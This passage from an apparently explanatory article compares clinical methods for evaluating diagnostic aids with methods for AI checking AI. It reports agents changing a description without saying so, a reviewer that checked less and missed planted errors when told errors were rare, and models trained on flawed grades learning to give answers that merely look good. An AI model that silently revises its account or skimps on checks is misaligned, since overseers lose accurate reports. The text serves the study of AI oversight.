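The difference between the last two columns doesn't prove that the models give more weight to radiologists than to tools. The radiologist's statement always reached the agent, while the tool's finding appeared only if the agent called the tool. Sonnet 5 didn't call it in 7 of its 15 cases, and it gave up its right answer in 3 of the other 8, or 38 percent. The two findings also arrived in different formats, and 20 questions are too few to estimate any of these rates precisely.

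The agents almost never mentioned in their explanations that the new finding conflicted with what they had seen. Opus 5 first described a patient's diaphragm as normally curved, then, after the false statement, wrote that the curve was gone. Someone reading only the final explanation would not have known that the agent had changed its description.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer checks less when it believes errors are rare. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 AI-written briefs, each with nine financial figures that it could look up in company filings. Twelve of the briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer corrected all 12 when it was told the true error rate of 30 percent. When it was told the rate was 3 percent, it looked up about seven fewer lines per brief, checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed 9 of the 12 errors. It still missed 7 when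 its instructions also said to treat the stated rate as unverified.

Lijo reports the 9 misses as 22.5 percent of all 40 briefs, but only 12 briefs contained an error, so the model missed 75 percent of the errors it could have found. In all 9 misses, the model never read a line that would have exposed the error. Whenever it did read such a line, it corrected the figure.

The reviewer was misinformed about the error rate, not careless. Its instructions valued each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours, so checking all nine lines (27 minutes) was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of briefs had an error (27 ÷ 600). The rate it was given was lower, so skipping a full check made sense. Like a hospital, an AI checker therefore needs an accurate, current estimate of the error rate.

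### What carries over from clinical studies

The unaided baseline is the easiest part of the method to reuse. A company can have raters grade a random sample of answers without the assistant. If the checker is an AI, the company can run the same case with and without advice in separate sessions that share no memory, so it needs no washout period. Repeated runs without advice also show how often the checker changes its answer by chance.

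Investigators can plant errors in text more easily than in scans, but some kinds of error are easier to catch than others. When Lijo's reviewer could make between one and nine lookups, it caught 89 percent of errors in which one company's figure had replaced another's, but only 44 to 67 percent of the other kinds. The replaced figures were probably easier to spot because they appeared twice in the brief.

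Switching rates and break-even error rates also apply to checking AI output with AI help, if the rater or checker records an answer before seeing the advice. For the verdicts and reasoning that Jain and colleagues tested, the break-even error rate is about 47 percent, above the assistant's 39.5 percent error rate on those sentences. If a lost right answer counts three times as much as a gained one, the break-even rate falls to 23 percent, and the verdicts do more harm than good.

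### Where the comparison breaks down

A biopsy can settle whether a patient had cancer, but no comparable test can settle whether a long legal analysis or moral advice was right. Jain and colleagues expect reliable labels to become harder to collect as AI improves. In the earlier example of a faulty reference standard, wrong labels accounted for 28 percent of the AI's apparent errors when the AI was wrong on 5 percent of cases, and they would account for about two-thirds if it were wrong on 1 percent. Planting errors avoids this problem because investigators know what they changed, but it covers only the errors that someone thought to plant.

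The most important errors may also be much rarer than a missed tumor, and more harmful. Lijo notes that showing with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below a given threshold requires checking a number of outputs equal to about three divided by that threshold, and finding no errors. For a threshold of 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 outputs. If raters miss errors and a company trains a model on their grades, it may also teach the model to give answers that merely look good.

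Finally, the assistant may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Xu and colleagues warn of this but did not test for it. Jain and colleagues had one Gemini model check sentences written by another, although the checker's web searches gave it some independent information. Suppose an AI gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000. An assistant that misses a tenth of them leaves 5 unflagged, but one that shares half of the AI's mistakes leaves at least 25.

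Planted errors can hide this problem, because an assistant may easily catch a mistake that neither model would make. Investigators should also measure how often the assistant misses errors the checked system actually makes, and repeat the measurement when either model changes.
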